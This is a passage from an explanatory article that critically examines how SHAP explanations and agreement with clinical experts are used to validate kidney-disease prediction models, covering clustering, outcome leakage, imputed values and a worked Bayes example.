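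The inputs were evenly spread, so the clusters came entirely from the rule that turned inputs into classes. The same can happen with patients. A tree model that splits at an eGFR of 60 may give patients at 59 and 61 quite different SHAP values, and a clustering algorithm could then put two nearly identical patients in different groups.

The type of model matters too. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, compared a single decision tree, boosted trees and a neural network. All three produced the four main clusters in the simulation. On data from 2,422 people in an Alzheimer's study, the results diverged:

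- The single tree's clusters matched its leaves, the end points of its yes/no decisions.
- The boosted trees split each diagnosis into several subgroups.
- The neural network showed a continuous range from mild impairment to Alzheimer's disease, with healthy people apart.

The models were 91% to 93% accurate, so accuracy gave no reason to trust one clustering result over another. The comparison is imperfect because the network could use only the 737 people with complete records, but Lin and Fukuyama write that tree structure encourages clustering. For the boosted trees, their earlier paper found three clusters of Alzheimer's patients in this dataset, but their later one found two. In both papers, the Alzheimer's clusters they compared differed mainly in how much of the prediction SHAP attributed to each of two overlapping measures of cognition.

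### Acute kidney injury during cancer immunotherapy

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours, but they can also lead it to attack the kidneys. Patients on these drugs may develop acute kidney injury (AKI) for other reasons, such as dehydration, infection, another drug or the cancer itself. Doctors need to know the cause, partly because AKI often interrupts cancer treatment. In *Interpretable machine learning-based individual analysis of acute kidney injury in immune checkpoint inhibitor therapy*, a study from Kyoto University Hospital, Sakuragi, Uchino and colleagues (2024) applied the method to this problem and tried to infer the causes from SHAP values.

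The study used the records of 616 patients, of whom 112 (18.2%) had at least one episode of AKI, defined by a rise in creatinine. The model used 287 inputs, with repeated measurements from the previous four weeks grouped by week, to predict whether AKI would develop within seven days. It reached an AUROC of 0.880 on the 20% of patients held back for testing. The model consisted of boosted trees. The clustering step would work the same way for a neural network because it needs only a table of SHAP values, though a network's values would usually be approximate and the clusters might be less distinct.

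Sakuragi and colleagues then used hierarchical clustering to group the 112 patients by their SHAP values from immediately before the first episode. This method starts with each patient in a separate cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. The result is a branching diagram, and cutting it at different heights gives different numbers of clusters. The researchers chose four clusters by visually inspecting the diagram.

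Three nephrologists, working independently of the model and each other, had reviewed the patients' charts and written down what they thought had caused the AKI. Each patient received one of six labels for the main cause based on these notes. This is a strength of the study, since nobody could adjust a diagnosis to fit a cluster.

The abstract concludes that the leading causes in each cluster "were all clinically interpretable, which conventional approaches cannot obtain". The study's own table gives these figures:

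| | Cluster 1 (30 patients) | Cluster 2 (13) | Cluster 3 (30) | Cluster 4 (39) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypovolaemia (low fluid volume) | 30% | 15% | 23% | 18% | 0.634 |
| Cancer cachexia (severe wasting) | 20% | 8% | 17% | 36% | 0.125 |
| Infection | 10% | 8% | 17% | 18% | 0.765 |
| Drug-related | 23% | 46% | 33% | 18% | 0.174 |
| Obstruction | 10% | 15% | 0% | 5% | 0.142 |
| Other | 7% | 8% | 10% | 5% | 0.953 |
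| AKI arose in an inpatient | 10% | 46% | 23% | 92% | below 0.05 |

No cause differed significantly in frequency between the clusters. The counts behind the table give a Cramér's V of about 0.22 between cluster and cause, and randomly shuffling the labels would give about 0.21 on average. Knowing a patient's cluster would hardly help a doctor guess the cause. Guessing "drug-related" for everyone would be right for 30 of the 112 patients, and guessing the most common cause in each cluster would be right for 39. Some of this small gain comes from choosing each cluster's guess after seeing the labels.

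Sakuragi and colleagues acknowledge that the proportions did not differ significantly between clusters, but point to an uneven distribution of labels within clusters 3 and 4. Their results match those of a test of whether all six labels are equally common within a cluster. But the labels aren't equally common among all 112 patients, where 30 cases were drug-related and only 7 were due to obstruction. A random group of 39 patients could easily be uneven in the same way, so such a test can't show that a cluster has a distinctive cause.

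With a sample of only 112, the study could have missed real differences between clusters. The most likely one is in cachexia, at 36% in cluster 4 and 16% in the other three combined. That difference would be worth testing in new patients, but it is weak evidence that all four clusters are clinically meaningful. Clusters 2 and 3 have the same leading cause, and 70% of patients in cluster 1, which the study associates with hypovolaemia, had a main cause other than hypovolaemia.

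The clearest difference in the table is where the AKI arose. Of the 52 episodes in inpatients, 36 are in cluster 4. That cluster typically had high SHAP values for poor food intake and for markers of inflammation and tissue damage. Hospital staff can record inpatients' meals far more easily than those of people at home, so the model may be using food intake partly as a sign that a patient is in hospital. The researchers say that differences in data availability may have affected the attributions. Diuretics also had high SHAP values in the cluster, but this doesn't show that they caused the injury.

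### The survival difference

Survival in the 90 days after AKI differed between the clusters (p = 0.010) and was worst in cluster 4, although the model had received no information about deaths. This is the best evidence for the clusters. The researchers conclude that the clusters capture more than a combination of laboratory values and medications.

But laboratory values can predict death without SHAP. People with advanced cancer who are in hospital, inflamed and barely eating are more likely to die soon, whatever caused their AKI. The survival result is therefore good evidence that the clusters separate sicker patients from healthier ones, but weak evidence that they separate causes of AKI. Comparing survival between clusters among inpatients alone would help show whether the clusters add anything to that division.

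Sakuragi and colleagues also clustered the same patients by the raw values of the key inputs. They saw no distinctive pattern of causes in the three resulting clusters, and they take this as confirmation that SHAP is necessary. However, the SHAP clusters did not differ significantly in their causes either, and comparing two weak patterns by eye does not test whether they differ. The paper reports no survival test for the raw-value clusters. If those clusters also differed in survival, the main argument for using SHAP would no longer hold.

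The clustering included all 112 patients with AKI, although the model was trained on data from 80% of the study's patients. The training data therefore included the outcomes of most of the 112, and their SHAP values may partly reflect overfitting. Lin and Fukuyama's out-of-sample calculation would have avoided this.

### Testing whether clusters hold up

A cluster that appears in only one sample of patients is of little use. Researchers can test for this by bootstrapping: they draw a new sample of the same size from the original patients, with repeats allowed, and cluster again. They then match each original cluster to the most similar new one and calculate the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of patients in both clusters divided by the number in either. If a cluster of 39 matches a new one of 35 and they share 30 patients, the coefficient is 30/44, or 0.68. *A peri-tumoral TREM2-high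 myeloid state, myeloid continuum polarization, and white matter disconnection*, a study of brain tumours, counts a cluster as stable if its average coefficient over many samples is at least 0.75.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the stability of clusters of SHAP values in *Explainable machine learning reveals threshold associations and distinct phenotypes linking migraine features*, a study of migraine and brain lesions in 171 women. They found three clusters, with average Jaccard coefficients of 0.64 (age-dominant), 0.77 (cumulative-risk) and 0.58 (migraine-dominant). Only the cumulative-risk cluster passed the 0.75 mark for stability. The clusters also overlapped considerably, and the underlying model explained only 22% of the variation in lesion volume.

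Two other checks by Yang and colleagues would suit the Kyoto study well. To see whether the clusters merely reflected age, they clustered the 87 women aged 38 to 60 separately, and these clusters agreed closely with the original ones (an adjusted Rand index of 0.92). The Kyoto researchers could likewise cluster inpatients separately. Yang and colleagues also compared the SHAP clusters with clusters of raw values. Agreement was only 0.07, so the two sets were clearly different, although that alone doesn't make the SHAP clusters better.

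Rerunning k-means with new random starting points is a much weaker test. *Unsupervised Descriptive Phenotyping of Cardiometabolic Laboratory Patterns from a Routine Five-Analyte Panel* notes that this measures whether the algorithm finds the same clusters each time, not whether the clusters are valid.

Resampling can also overstate how stable clusters are if the trained model stays the same. *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders* clustered the hidden features of a network trained on intensive-care records. When the researchers resampled the patients but kept the same network, the adjusted Rand index between the new and original clusters was 0.954. When they retrained the network on each sample, it fell to 0.406. SHAP values also depend on a trained model, so a study of SHAP clusters should repeat training, attribution and clustering for each sample.

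Researchers should fix the number of clusters, or a rule for choosing it, before they look at causes or survival. *Explainable Mortality Prediction for Liver Transplant Candidates with Hepatocellular Carcinoma* used statistical indices and clinical interpretation to choose seven SHAP clusters. This is a sensible way to produce groups that doctors can use, but because clinical interpretation helped determine the number of clusters, the fact that they make clinical sense isn't independent evidence for them. In the Kyoto study, the researchers chose four clusters by eye, which leaves a similar doubt. They could reduce it by also reporting the results for three, five and six clusters.

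Labels should come from doctors who don't know the clusters, as they did in Kyoto. In a stricter version, a nephrologist who hadn't seen the labels would also look at each cluster's SHAP values and write down which cause should dominate, before anyone compared labels with clusters. If the prediction for cluster 4 were cachexia and the labels matched, that would be much stronger evidence than an explanation written afterwards. The study should also measure how often the labelling doctors agree with one another. Another weakness of the Kyoto labels is that biopsies confirmed only a few of the suspected immune reactions.

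The last check is to apply the original model and cluster centres, unchanged, to patients at a second hospital. *Explainable SHAP-space fall risk profiling from electronic health records* did part of this for falls in hospital. It found clusters among 3,016 patients whose falls the model had detected, then assigned separate test patients to the same cluster centres and measured how often each group fell. Patients from another hospital would make the test harder, because differences in who gets which blood tests can change both the predictions and the SHAP values. Sakuragi and colleagues say external validation is needed.

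*Plasma proteomics defines two reproducible subphenotypes of sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* (2026) made several of these checks, but it clustered patients by blood proteins instead of SHAP values. The researchers ran 12 clustering algorithms 50 times each and tried between two and six clusters. They chose two because that number left the fewest pairs of patients together in some runs and apart in others. They applied the procedure in three cohorts of 319, 169 and 611 patients. This is much stronger evidence of repeatability than a diagram cut by eye. But because the comparison started at two clusters, it could not rule out that the patients form a single continuous range.

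## Agreement produced by the outcome, the chosen inputs and the data

Before training a model, developers decide how to define the outcome, which inputs to include and whose records to use. Any of these decisions can put the expected measurements at the top of a SHAP chart, whatever else the model learns. Acute kidney injury is the clearest case, because doctors diagnose it partly from creatinine, which is also a standard input to the models that predict it.

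### An outcome defined by an input

Some of the agreement is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a patient's creatinine changes over the next day by a random amount, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.15 mg/dl, regardless of what is happening in the kidneys. If $r$ is the rise since yesterday and $\Delta$ is the next change, the chance of crossing KDIGO's threshold of 0.3 mg/dl is

$$P(\text{AKI})=P(\Delta\ge 0.3-r)$$

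If the outcome is a total rise in creatinine of 0.3 mg/dL, a patient whose creatinine has not risen has about a 2% chance of reaching it. A patient who is already up by 0.2 needs only another 0.1 and has about a 25% chance. Any accurate model of these patients has to rank creatinine high, even though the changes in creatinine are pure noise.

Nie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Transformer with Adaptive Mutation-Locking for Early Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury*, treat a high rank for creatinine as a reason to trust their model, CT-Former. It is a deep network that takes in 50 vital signs, laboratory results and fluid records at irregular times. They built it with the records of 18,419 patients at a Boston hospital, using one intensive-care stay of at least 48 hours from each patient.

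They counted a stay as AKI if it met any of KDIGO's creatinine or urine criteria, and dated the onset to the first moment when it did. To keep the outcome out of the inputs, they cut each AKI patient's record at the onset or 6, 12, 18 or 24 hours before it. CT-Former had a higher AUROC than every model they compared it with, including boosted trees:

| Hours between end of record and onset | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
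|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-Former | 0.887 | 0.847 | 0.810 | 0.778 | 0.765 |
| Boosted trees | 0.807 | 0.755 | 0.737 | 0.725 | 0.707 |

With a gap of 0 hours, the record runs up to the diagnosis and may include the creatinine result used to make it. With a gap of 24 hours, the record can't include that result. The AUROC of 0.765 is still well above chance, so CT-Former seems to do more than restate the diagnosis. However, Nie and colleagues describe cutting off the records only for patients with AKI. If the other patients' records ended at a different stage of their stay, such as discharge, the network could partly tell the groups apart by where the records end.

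For the detailed explanation, Nie and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to one patient. The network had put this patient's risk of AKI at 90%, and the patient did develop it. Creatinine had the largest attribution. They point out that KDIGO bases the diagnosis mainly on creatinine, and conclude: "This alignment establishes the fundamental trustworthiness of the causal architecture."

A much cruder program would pass the same test. A rule that raises an alarm whenever creatinine is 0.2 mg/dl above its lowest value in the past two days would have all of its attributions on creatinine, so it would match KDIGO's creatinine criteria very well without having learned anything.

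Respiratory rate and the carbon dioxide pressure of the blood also had unexpectedly high attributions. Nie and colleagues explain that failing kidneys let acid build up and that patients breathe faster to compensate. They take this as proof that the model is not just memorising kidney markers. High attributions therefore counted in the model's favour both for creatinine, which is part of the definition of AKI, and for breathing, which is not, so it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the model.

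The breathing explanation may be correct, but pneumonia and sepsis also make people breathe fast, and both can lead to AKI in other ways. If the patient was compensating for acid, the carbon dioxide pressure and bicarbonate should both have been low. Neither value can be read from the size of an attribution, but the patient's record could help settle the question.

A single correct prediction also doesn't show what mistakes the network makes. If another patient's creatinine rose from 0.8 to 1.0 mg/dl and then fell back, the network might raise a false alarm with an equally convincing explanation. A random sample of false alarms and missed cases would be more informative than one correct prediction.

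CT-Former also has a built-in explanation, which Nie and colleagues call a causal matrix. Its entries describe how strongly each time step influences later ones, and the network sets any entry that would let a later step influence an earlier one to zero. The network then sums each column and gives time steps with high totals more weight in a summary of the record. A gate mixes this summary with another computed from the patient's whole history. For the same patient, the matrix had high values 10, 7 and 3 hours before the prediction, and Nie and colleagues report that these match the times TimeSHAP identified.

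This is better evidence than agreement with KDIGO, because it compares the explanation with the network's calculations. But it comes from one patient, and the matrix describes only one of the two summaries. When the gate gives more weight to the other summary, the matrix may have little to do with the prediction. The order of events also doesn't establish that an earlier event caused a later one.

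### Early warning or restated diagnosis

Creatinine is still a legitimate input. A nephrologist would also look at an early rise, and the level before the illness matters because people with CKD are more likely to develop AKI. Leaving creatinine out would probably make the model less accurate without making it more trustworthy. The model's usefulness depends on how much warning it gives beyond what a doctor can see in the latest blood test.

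This can't be determined from the lead times in the table, because onset is the time of a measurement, not of the injury. Nie and colleagues note that creatinine typically stays in the normal range until the kidneys have lost more than half of their filtration. If staff draw blood every morning, damage that occurs in the evening gets the next morning's timestamp, so a prediction made "6 hours before onset" may come after the injury.

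Four comparisons would help separate early warning from restating the diagnosis:

- **A creatinine-only model.** Developers could train a simple model on the latest creatinine and its recent change. If it had an AUROC of 0.84 six hours ahead, the other 49 inputs and the deep network would be adding very little.
- **Patients who still look well.** They could report the AUROC for patients whose creatinine and urine output have not changed yet. In the example with random changes, all of these patients have the same 2% risk, so no model could do better than 0.5.
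- **Predictions at fixed times.** They could run the model every six hours on every patient. On a real ward, nobody knows when the onset will be, so nobody can count back from it.
- **Another outcome.** They could check whether the predictions also anticipate dialysis, or a rise in the damage biomarkers that KDIGO's draft definition includes.

Good results for patients who still look well would be the most convincing. SHAP values for this group would also be more interesting, because creatinine could not rank highest just because it had started to rise.

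Models that predict kidney failure have a similar problem if the outcome includes an eGFR below 15. A patient with an eGFR of 16 could meet that definition with a slightly lower result on the next blood test, while a patient at 50 would have to lose most of their remaining kidney function.

### Inputs from an accepted list

A list of accepted inputs can produce agreement even when the outcome is entirely separate from them. KFDeep takes its eight inputs from the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, and its SHAP analysis ranked uACR and eGFR highest. There are

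$$\binom{8}{2}=\frac{8\times 7}{2}=28$$

ways to choose two inputs out of eight. A random ranking would therefore put this pair on top, in either order, once in 28 times, or 3.6% of the time.

The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a random ranking was never a realistic possibility. KFDeep ranked patients well in its external cohorts, which would be difficult without using the two strongest predictors of kidney failure. Almost any accurate model with these eight inputs has to rely on uACR and eGFR. A plain logistic regression would very probably produce the same top two, and so would the equation.

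The list of inputs also limits what could look wrong on the chart. If it leaves out the hospital, the day of the week and the number of blood tests, none of them can appear. Choosing inputs this way is sensible because it removes some shortcuts, but it also means that the chart looks sensible because of the people who chose the inputs. Nie and colleagues also chose CT-Former's 50 inputs based on clinical consensus.

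A model can still use some shortcuts after its inputs are chosen. KFDeep also uses the time between visits, but a chart of the eight medical inputs has no bar for it.

Developers could make agreement with medical knowledge harder to achieve by adding decoy inputs, such as random numbers, the patient's bed number and the weekday of the blood test. They would then retrain the model and check how the decoys rank in importance. If the bed number ranked third, they would have found a serious problem. If all the decoys ranked last, uACR and eGFR would at least have ranked above some inputs that nobody had selected for medical relevance.

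Nephrologists could also write down the order they expect for the other six inputs before seeing the chart. Six inputs have 720 possible orders, so a close match would be much less likely to happen by chance, although nephrologists could work out part of the order from the published equation.

### Four hundred records that are too easy to sort

How the data were collected can matter more than the choice of model. *Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (Yang and Zhao, 2026) reanalysed the 400-record dataset that Ahmad and colleagues also used. The dataset comes from a public repository run by the University of California, Irvine (UCI), and contains 250 people with CKD and 150 without. It is widely used for teaching and comparing algorithms.

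The dataset has 24 inputs, and a nephrologist could give a medical reason for including any of them. They include creatinine, urea, urine findings, blood counts, electrolytes, diabetes, high blood pressure, poor appetite and swollen feet. Some, such as albumin in the urine, are part of the diagnosis, and others, such as anaemia, are often consequences of the disease. The records have no dates, so nobody can check which measurements came before the diagnosis. A model trained on these records learns to recognise existing CKD, which is easier than predicting who will develop it.

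Yang and Zhao tested 81 combinations of algorithms, input formats and ways of handling missing values. To prevent leakage, they calculated every fill-in value and scaling factor from the training records alone, and AUROC was still at or near 1. When they deliberately used all the records for these calculations, average accuracy changed by less than 0.01, so this common form of leakage doesn't explain the near-perfect scores.

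They then removed groups of inputs and retrained one of the best models, built from many decision trees. For comparison, predicting CKD for everyone would be 62.5% accurate.

| Inputs | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| Without creatinine and urea | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Without urine markers of kidney damage | 0.956 | 0.996 |
| Without blood-cell measurements and anaemia | 0.993 | 0.998 |
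| Without any of these three groups | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| Only creatinine and urine albumin | 0.875 | 0.952 |
| Only age, blood pressure, blood sugar, urine sugar, hypertension, diabetes and coronary disease | 0.837 | 0.959 |

Creatinine is central to the definition of CKD, but removing it along with urea made almost no difference because the other inputs could replace them. Removing the kidney, urine and blood inputs together cut accuracy from 0.99 to 0.89. Yang and Zhao conclude that the near-perfect results depend largely on measurements that define CKD or follow from it.

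The last row of the table is stranger, because these seven inputs should not identify CKD with an AUROC of 0.96 in an ordinary clinic, where many people with diabetes and hypertension have healthy kidneys. The people without CKD in this dataset were probably much healthier than the patients a doctor would want to distinguish from those with CKD. A model could score well by separating healthy people from ill people, and its SHAP chart would still show only accepted risk factors for CKD.

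That may be why hypertension had the largest global importance in the model with all 24 inputs, at 0.099 on the probability scale, followed by urine albumin at 0.091. But when Yang and Zhao removed hypertension and retrained the model, accuracy fell by only 0.001. Specific gravity ranked fourth by SHAP, and removing it lowered accuracy by 0.024, the most of any single input.

Both results can be right, because a retrained model can make up for the missing input with others. Yang and Zhao also could not distinguish the effect of removing any single input from the normal variation between test folds, and they consider hypertension and albumin too close to rank. The ranking also depends on how the inputs are formatted. The software gives each category its own column, and when Yang and Zhao ranked single columns, "no albumin in the urine" came first instead of hypertension.

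A paper could have reported any of these rankings and called it medically coherent. Ahmad and colleagues found that specific gravity ranked first and took that as support for their network. They could have drawn the same conclusion if hypertension had ranked first.

### What missing results give away

Yang and Zhao also trained models without any of the measurements, using only 24 yes/no indicators of whether each input's value was missing. Logistic regression on these indicators reached an AUROC of 0.85, and a model built from decision trees reached 0.88. Both results would be respectable for a model that was given patients' kidney, blood and age data.

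Records of people with CKD were missing 3.6 values on average, compared with 0.7 for people without it. Potassium, for example, was missing for 33% of people with CKD and 3% of those without. In many hospitals one would expect the opposite, because doctors order more tests for sicker patients. The pattern probably reflects how this dataset was compiled, and a model that relied on the pattern could fail elsewhere.

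A model can learn from missing values that have been filled in to look like real measurements. Packed cell volume, which is low in anaemia, was missing for 67 people with CKD and 4 without. Developers often fill such gaps with the median. If the median is 40%, the data then contain 71 inserted values of exactly 40, 94% of them for people with CKD. A decision tree can isolate most of these records, along with a few genuine results of 40, by splitting just below and just above 40. It can then predict a high risk for everyone in that group.

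SHAP would correctly attribute the prediction to the "packed cell volume" column. A doctor would read this as a sign of anaemia, which is common in CKD. But nobody measured this patient's packed cell volume, the value in the record is normal, and the prediction is based on the test being missing.

Creatinine is less prone to this problem in the UCI data because it was missing about equally often in both groups (5% and 3%). The risk therefore differs between inputs, and a chart of SHAP values does not show it.

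It is less clear how much the near-perfect models relied on missing values. Yang and Zhao filled in each missing number with 20 different plausible values instead of one, which makes inserted numbers harder to recognise. Accuracy changed by at most 0.006, so the models evidently did not need a recognisable inserted number to do well. Yang and Zhao warn, however, that even this version may benefit from the pattern of missing values. They still filled gaps in non-numerical inputs, such as the appearance of red blood cells, with the most common category.

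Deleting incomplete records does not solve the problem, and here it mainly created a different and easier task. It left only 43 of the 250 people with CKD but 115 of the 150 without, and 8 of the 27 combinations tested on this smaller group had perfect scores in cross-validation.

As a simple check, any developer of a kidney model could train a model on the missing-value indicators alone. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that these indicators contain little usable information about the outcome. If the AUROC is well above 0.5, developers should report SHAP values separately for measured and inserted values.

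### KFDeep's identical uACR values

KFDeep needs this check for uACR, one of its two leading inputs. In its cohort, the lower quartile and the median of uACR are both 11.9 mg/g, so at least a quarter of the patients have practically the same value. Real uACR measurements range from a few mg/g to several thousand, so they would not produce this by chance. KFDeep's code inserts a value of about 11.9 when uACR is missing, which is the most obvious explanation.

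Some of these patients may instead have had a dipstick test, in which a strip changes colour according to the protein in the urine. The test gives only rough grades, such as negative, trace or 1+. One common formula for converting these grades to uACR also turns a negative result into about 11.9 mg/g.

A converted value is better than no information, but it is much less precise than a measurement. In *Comparison of urine dipstick and albumin:creatinine ratio for chronic kidney disease screening*, Park, Baek and colleagues (2017) studied 20,759 Korean adults. The dipstick showed at least a trace of protein in 9.1% of them, while 7.2% had a uACR of 30 mg/g or more. Park and colleagues still describe uACR as the more sensitive test, so the dipstick must have flagged some people with a normal uACR and missed others with a raised one. Assigning 11.9 to everyone with a negative dipstick hides the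 raised uACR that some of them have.

The identical values make KFDeep's SHAP chart harder to interpret. A negative SHAP value for a uACR of 11.9 means that this input lowered the patient's predicted risk of kidney failure, which could reflect either a normal test result or the doctors' decision not to test. If doctors mostly order uACR for patients they are worried about, the network may have learned that untested patients tend to do well. The chart would still label that effect "uACR".

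This could be dangerous for an untested patient who is losing a lot of albumin. The code would insert 11.9, the network would predict a lower risk than it should, and the explanation would show a normal uACR as the reason. A nephrologist who saw only the chart would see nothing wrong.

Real differences in albumin loss probably still account for much of uACR's importance in KFDeep, because albumin loss is very strongly linked with kidney failure. The developers could test this by counting how many uACR values came from a laboratory measurement, a dipstick or the code's default, and calculating AUROC and uACR's global importance for each group. If uACR still ranked near the top among patients with a laboratory measurement, it would be fair to say that KFDeep uses albumin loss itself.

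## How much evidence expert agreement supplies

A model can match medical knowledge regardless of how good it is, because its outcome is defined by creatinine, its inputs were carefully chosen, or missing tests were given a default value. A match can still count as evidence, but the strength of that evidence depends mainly on how often a flawed model would also match.

### The arithmetic of a passed check

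Call a model sound if it would predict well for new patients and doesn't depend on a shortcut that could harm some of them. Suppose that 70% of the models that nephrologists see are sound, and that nephrologists approve the SHAP charts of 95% of the sound models and 80% of the flawed ones. These rates are illustrative, not measured. For 1,000 models they give:

| | Sound models | Flawed models | Share that are sound |
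|---|---|---|---|
| Nephrologists approve the chart | 665 | 240 | 73% |
| Nephrologists reject the chart | 35 | 60 | 37% |

The first row is an application of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{approved})=\frac{0.70\times 0.95}{0.70\times 0.95+0.30\times 0.80}\approx 0.73$$

Expert approval raises confidence in the model only from 70% to 73%. If experts approved just 20% of flawed models, the same formula would give 92%.

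Each approval multiplies the odds that the model is sound by the ratio of the approval rate for sound models to the rate for flawed ones. This ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, in the first case and 4.75 in the second. Making nephrologists better at recognising sound models would barely help. Even if they approved every sound model, confidence would reach only 74% as long as they also approved 80% of the flawed ones.

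Asking more nephrologists adds limited evidence because they have read the same guidelines and are looking at the same chart. If one of them misses a flaw, the others probably will too. Approval from three of them would raise confidence to 80% if their mistakes were independent.

A rejected chart is much more informative than an accepted one, from which developers learn little. Rejection lowers confidence from 70% to 37%, even in the version of the check that flawed models usually pass, so it gives developers a good reason to investigate.

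The 80% is also an average over very different flaws. If a fifth of flawed models contain a gross error, such as a reversed label, a check that catches every gross error and misses every other flaw would give the same 80%. Approval would then rule out gross errors but give no information about whether the model relies on the number of blood tests or on a default value.

### The asthma rule

The best-known success of this kind of check comes from research on pneumonia. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers had also trained a less accurate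 model made of readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping patients with asthma alive.

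The researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthma input, but they worried that they couldn't see which other patterns needed repair. For instance, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive treatment. The team used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that they could change by hand.

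This is a strong argument for checking models against medical knowledge, because the usual performance tests would have missed the problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so using the asthma pattern would have improved a model's score. External validation would also have missed the problem if the other hospitals sent patients with asthma to intensive care too.

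The error was easy to see because the rule named one input, gave a direction, and contradicted something doctors firmly believed before the project began. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the project from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, points out that nobody needs a medical background to question the rule. The error would have been much harder to notice in a bar chart of global importance, which shows no direction and can hide rare effects. A neural network could also have spread the effect over related inputs, such as wheezing.

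Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on records of 14,199 of these patients. It adds up one curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care is the cause in all three cases. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no blood urea nitrogen measurement, which the dataset recorded as 0.

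Experts would find a partial distortion harder to spot than a reversal. Suppose an illness triples the risk of death without prompt treatment, but the patients in the data were treated promptly and had only 1.3 times the usual risk. The model's curve would rise for that illness, as doctors expect, but the model would badly underestimate the danger of sending these patients home.

In kidney medicine, the donor study by Schliephacke and colleagues gives some support to checking explanations against medical knowledge. Five of their six models had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.87. In all five, the donor's age had the largest global importance and a creatinine or eGFR measurement came second. The sixth, a single decision tree, had an AUROC of 0.68. Its most important input was a negative urine test for haemoglobin, and its top ten contained only one marker of kidney function. A nephrologist could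 have picked out the worst model from the charts alone. However, it was already identifiable by its low AUROC, so the study doesn't show whether the check can find a flawed model with a high AUROC.

### A transplant model with measured agreement

Most developers assert that an explanation agrees with medical knowledge without measuring the agreement. Kumar, Rauch and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Temporal Fusion Nexus*. Their deep network combines laboratory results and other measurements taken over time, fixed facts such as age and blood group, and the text of doctors' notes. They trained and tested it on records of 3,382 kidney transplants in Berlin to predict graft loss (loss of the transplanted kidney), rejection by the immune system, and death.

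A transplant specialist with more than 20 years of experience rated how relevant each input was to each outcome, on a scale from 1 (very relevant) to 5 (not relevant). The researchers compared the ratings with the inputs' global importance, using Spearman's rank correlation.

They don't give an interval for the correlations, but one can estimate it from the number of inputs. For a correlation $\rho$ over $n$ inputs, a rough 95% interval is

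$$\tanh\!\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The model has 26 inputs apart from the notes. If the specialist rated all of them, the results are:

| Outcome | AUROC | Correlation with the specialist | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graft loss | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.81 |
| Rejection | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.19 to 0.77 |
| Death | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.04 to 0.69 |

The true intervals are probably wider, because the formula assumes the inputs are independent, and creatinine and eGFR are not. The data are compatible with anything from weak to very strong agreement for graft loss, and they barely rule out no agreement for death. The abstract nevertheless reports that the attributions "confirmed alignment with clinical reasoning".

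The correlation of 0.62 is also hard to judge. It would be about as high as any model could be expected to reach if two transplant specialists' ratings correlated at only 0.6, but disappointing if they correlated at 0.9. The study had only one specialist, so the agreement between specialists is unknown, which the researchers name as a limitation. A comparison with a flawed model would be as useful as a second specialist's ratings. Creatinine and eGFR had the largest global importance for graft loss, while sex and blood group had little, which matches the specialist's view. A crude model that used little besides creatinine might get much of the same correlation.

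The notes are a bigger problem. A model that used only their text had an AUROC of about 0.95 for graft loss, nearly the same as the full model's 0.96, and adding the notes to the other data raised the AUROC by about 0.06. The researchers write that the contribution of particular pieces of text "remains opaque", so the specialist judged a ranking of the 26 named inputs that left out the notes.

Doctors' notes can contain conclusions as well as observations. If a doctor has written that a transplant is failing and the patient should prepare for dialysis, a network can predict graft loss from that sentence without having learned how creatinine relates to graft loss. To find out whether the full model works this way, the researchers could replace each patient's notes with another patient's, keep the other inputs the same, and measure how much the predictions change.

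They did run a test of this kind on the timing of the data. When they shuffled the order of each patient's measurements, the AUROC for graft loss fell from 0.96 to 0.71. Shuffled records are unrealistic, so part of the fall may come from the network handling unfamiliar input poorly. But the result is good evidence that the model uses the order of events, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what the model should use.

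### An explanation for every ranking

Medical knowledge often allows several results, so experts approve more flawed models than they would if it firmly predicted one. For example, high blood pressure damages the kidneys over time, but low blood pressure can deprive them of blood. High potassium can mean that the kidneys are failing to remove it, and low potassium can mean that the patient is taking diuretics or eating badly. A nephrologist can therefore give a respectable reason for whichever direction a SHAP chart shows, but a reason found after seeing the result is a rationalisation, even when the medicine behind it is correct.

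Papers that analyse the same patients can list the important inputs in different orders. Ahmad and colleagues used the public UCI dataset of 400 people and listed specific gravity and hypertension first among their seven chosen inputs. Elshewey, Selem and Abed (2025), in *Improved CKD classification based on explainable artificial intelligence*, almost certainly used the same dataset, since theirs has the same 24 inputs, number of patients and split between 250 and 150. Their list of the most important inputs also started with specific gravity, followed by albumin, haemoglobin, packed cell volume, red blood cell count, blood sugar and hypertension.

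Specific gravity, packed cell volume and hypertension appear in both lists of seven. Two lists of seven drawn at random from 24 inputs would share at least three about 32% of the time. Both papers say that their results fit clinical knowledge, but a list with hypertension first and albumin second would have fitted just as well.

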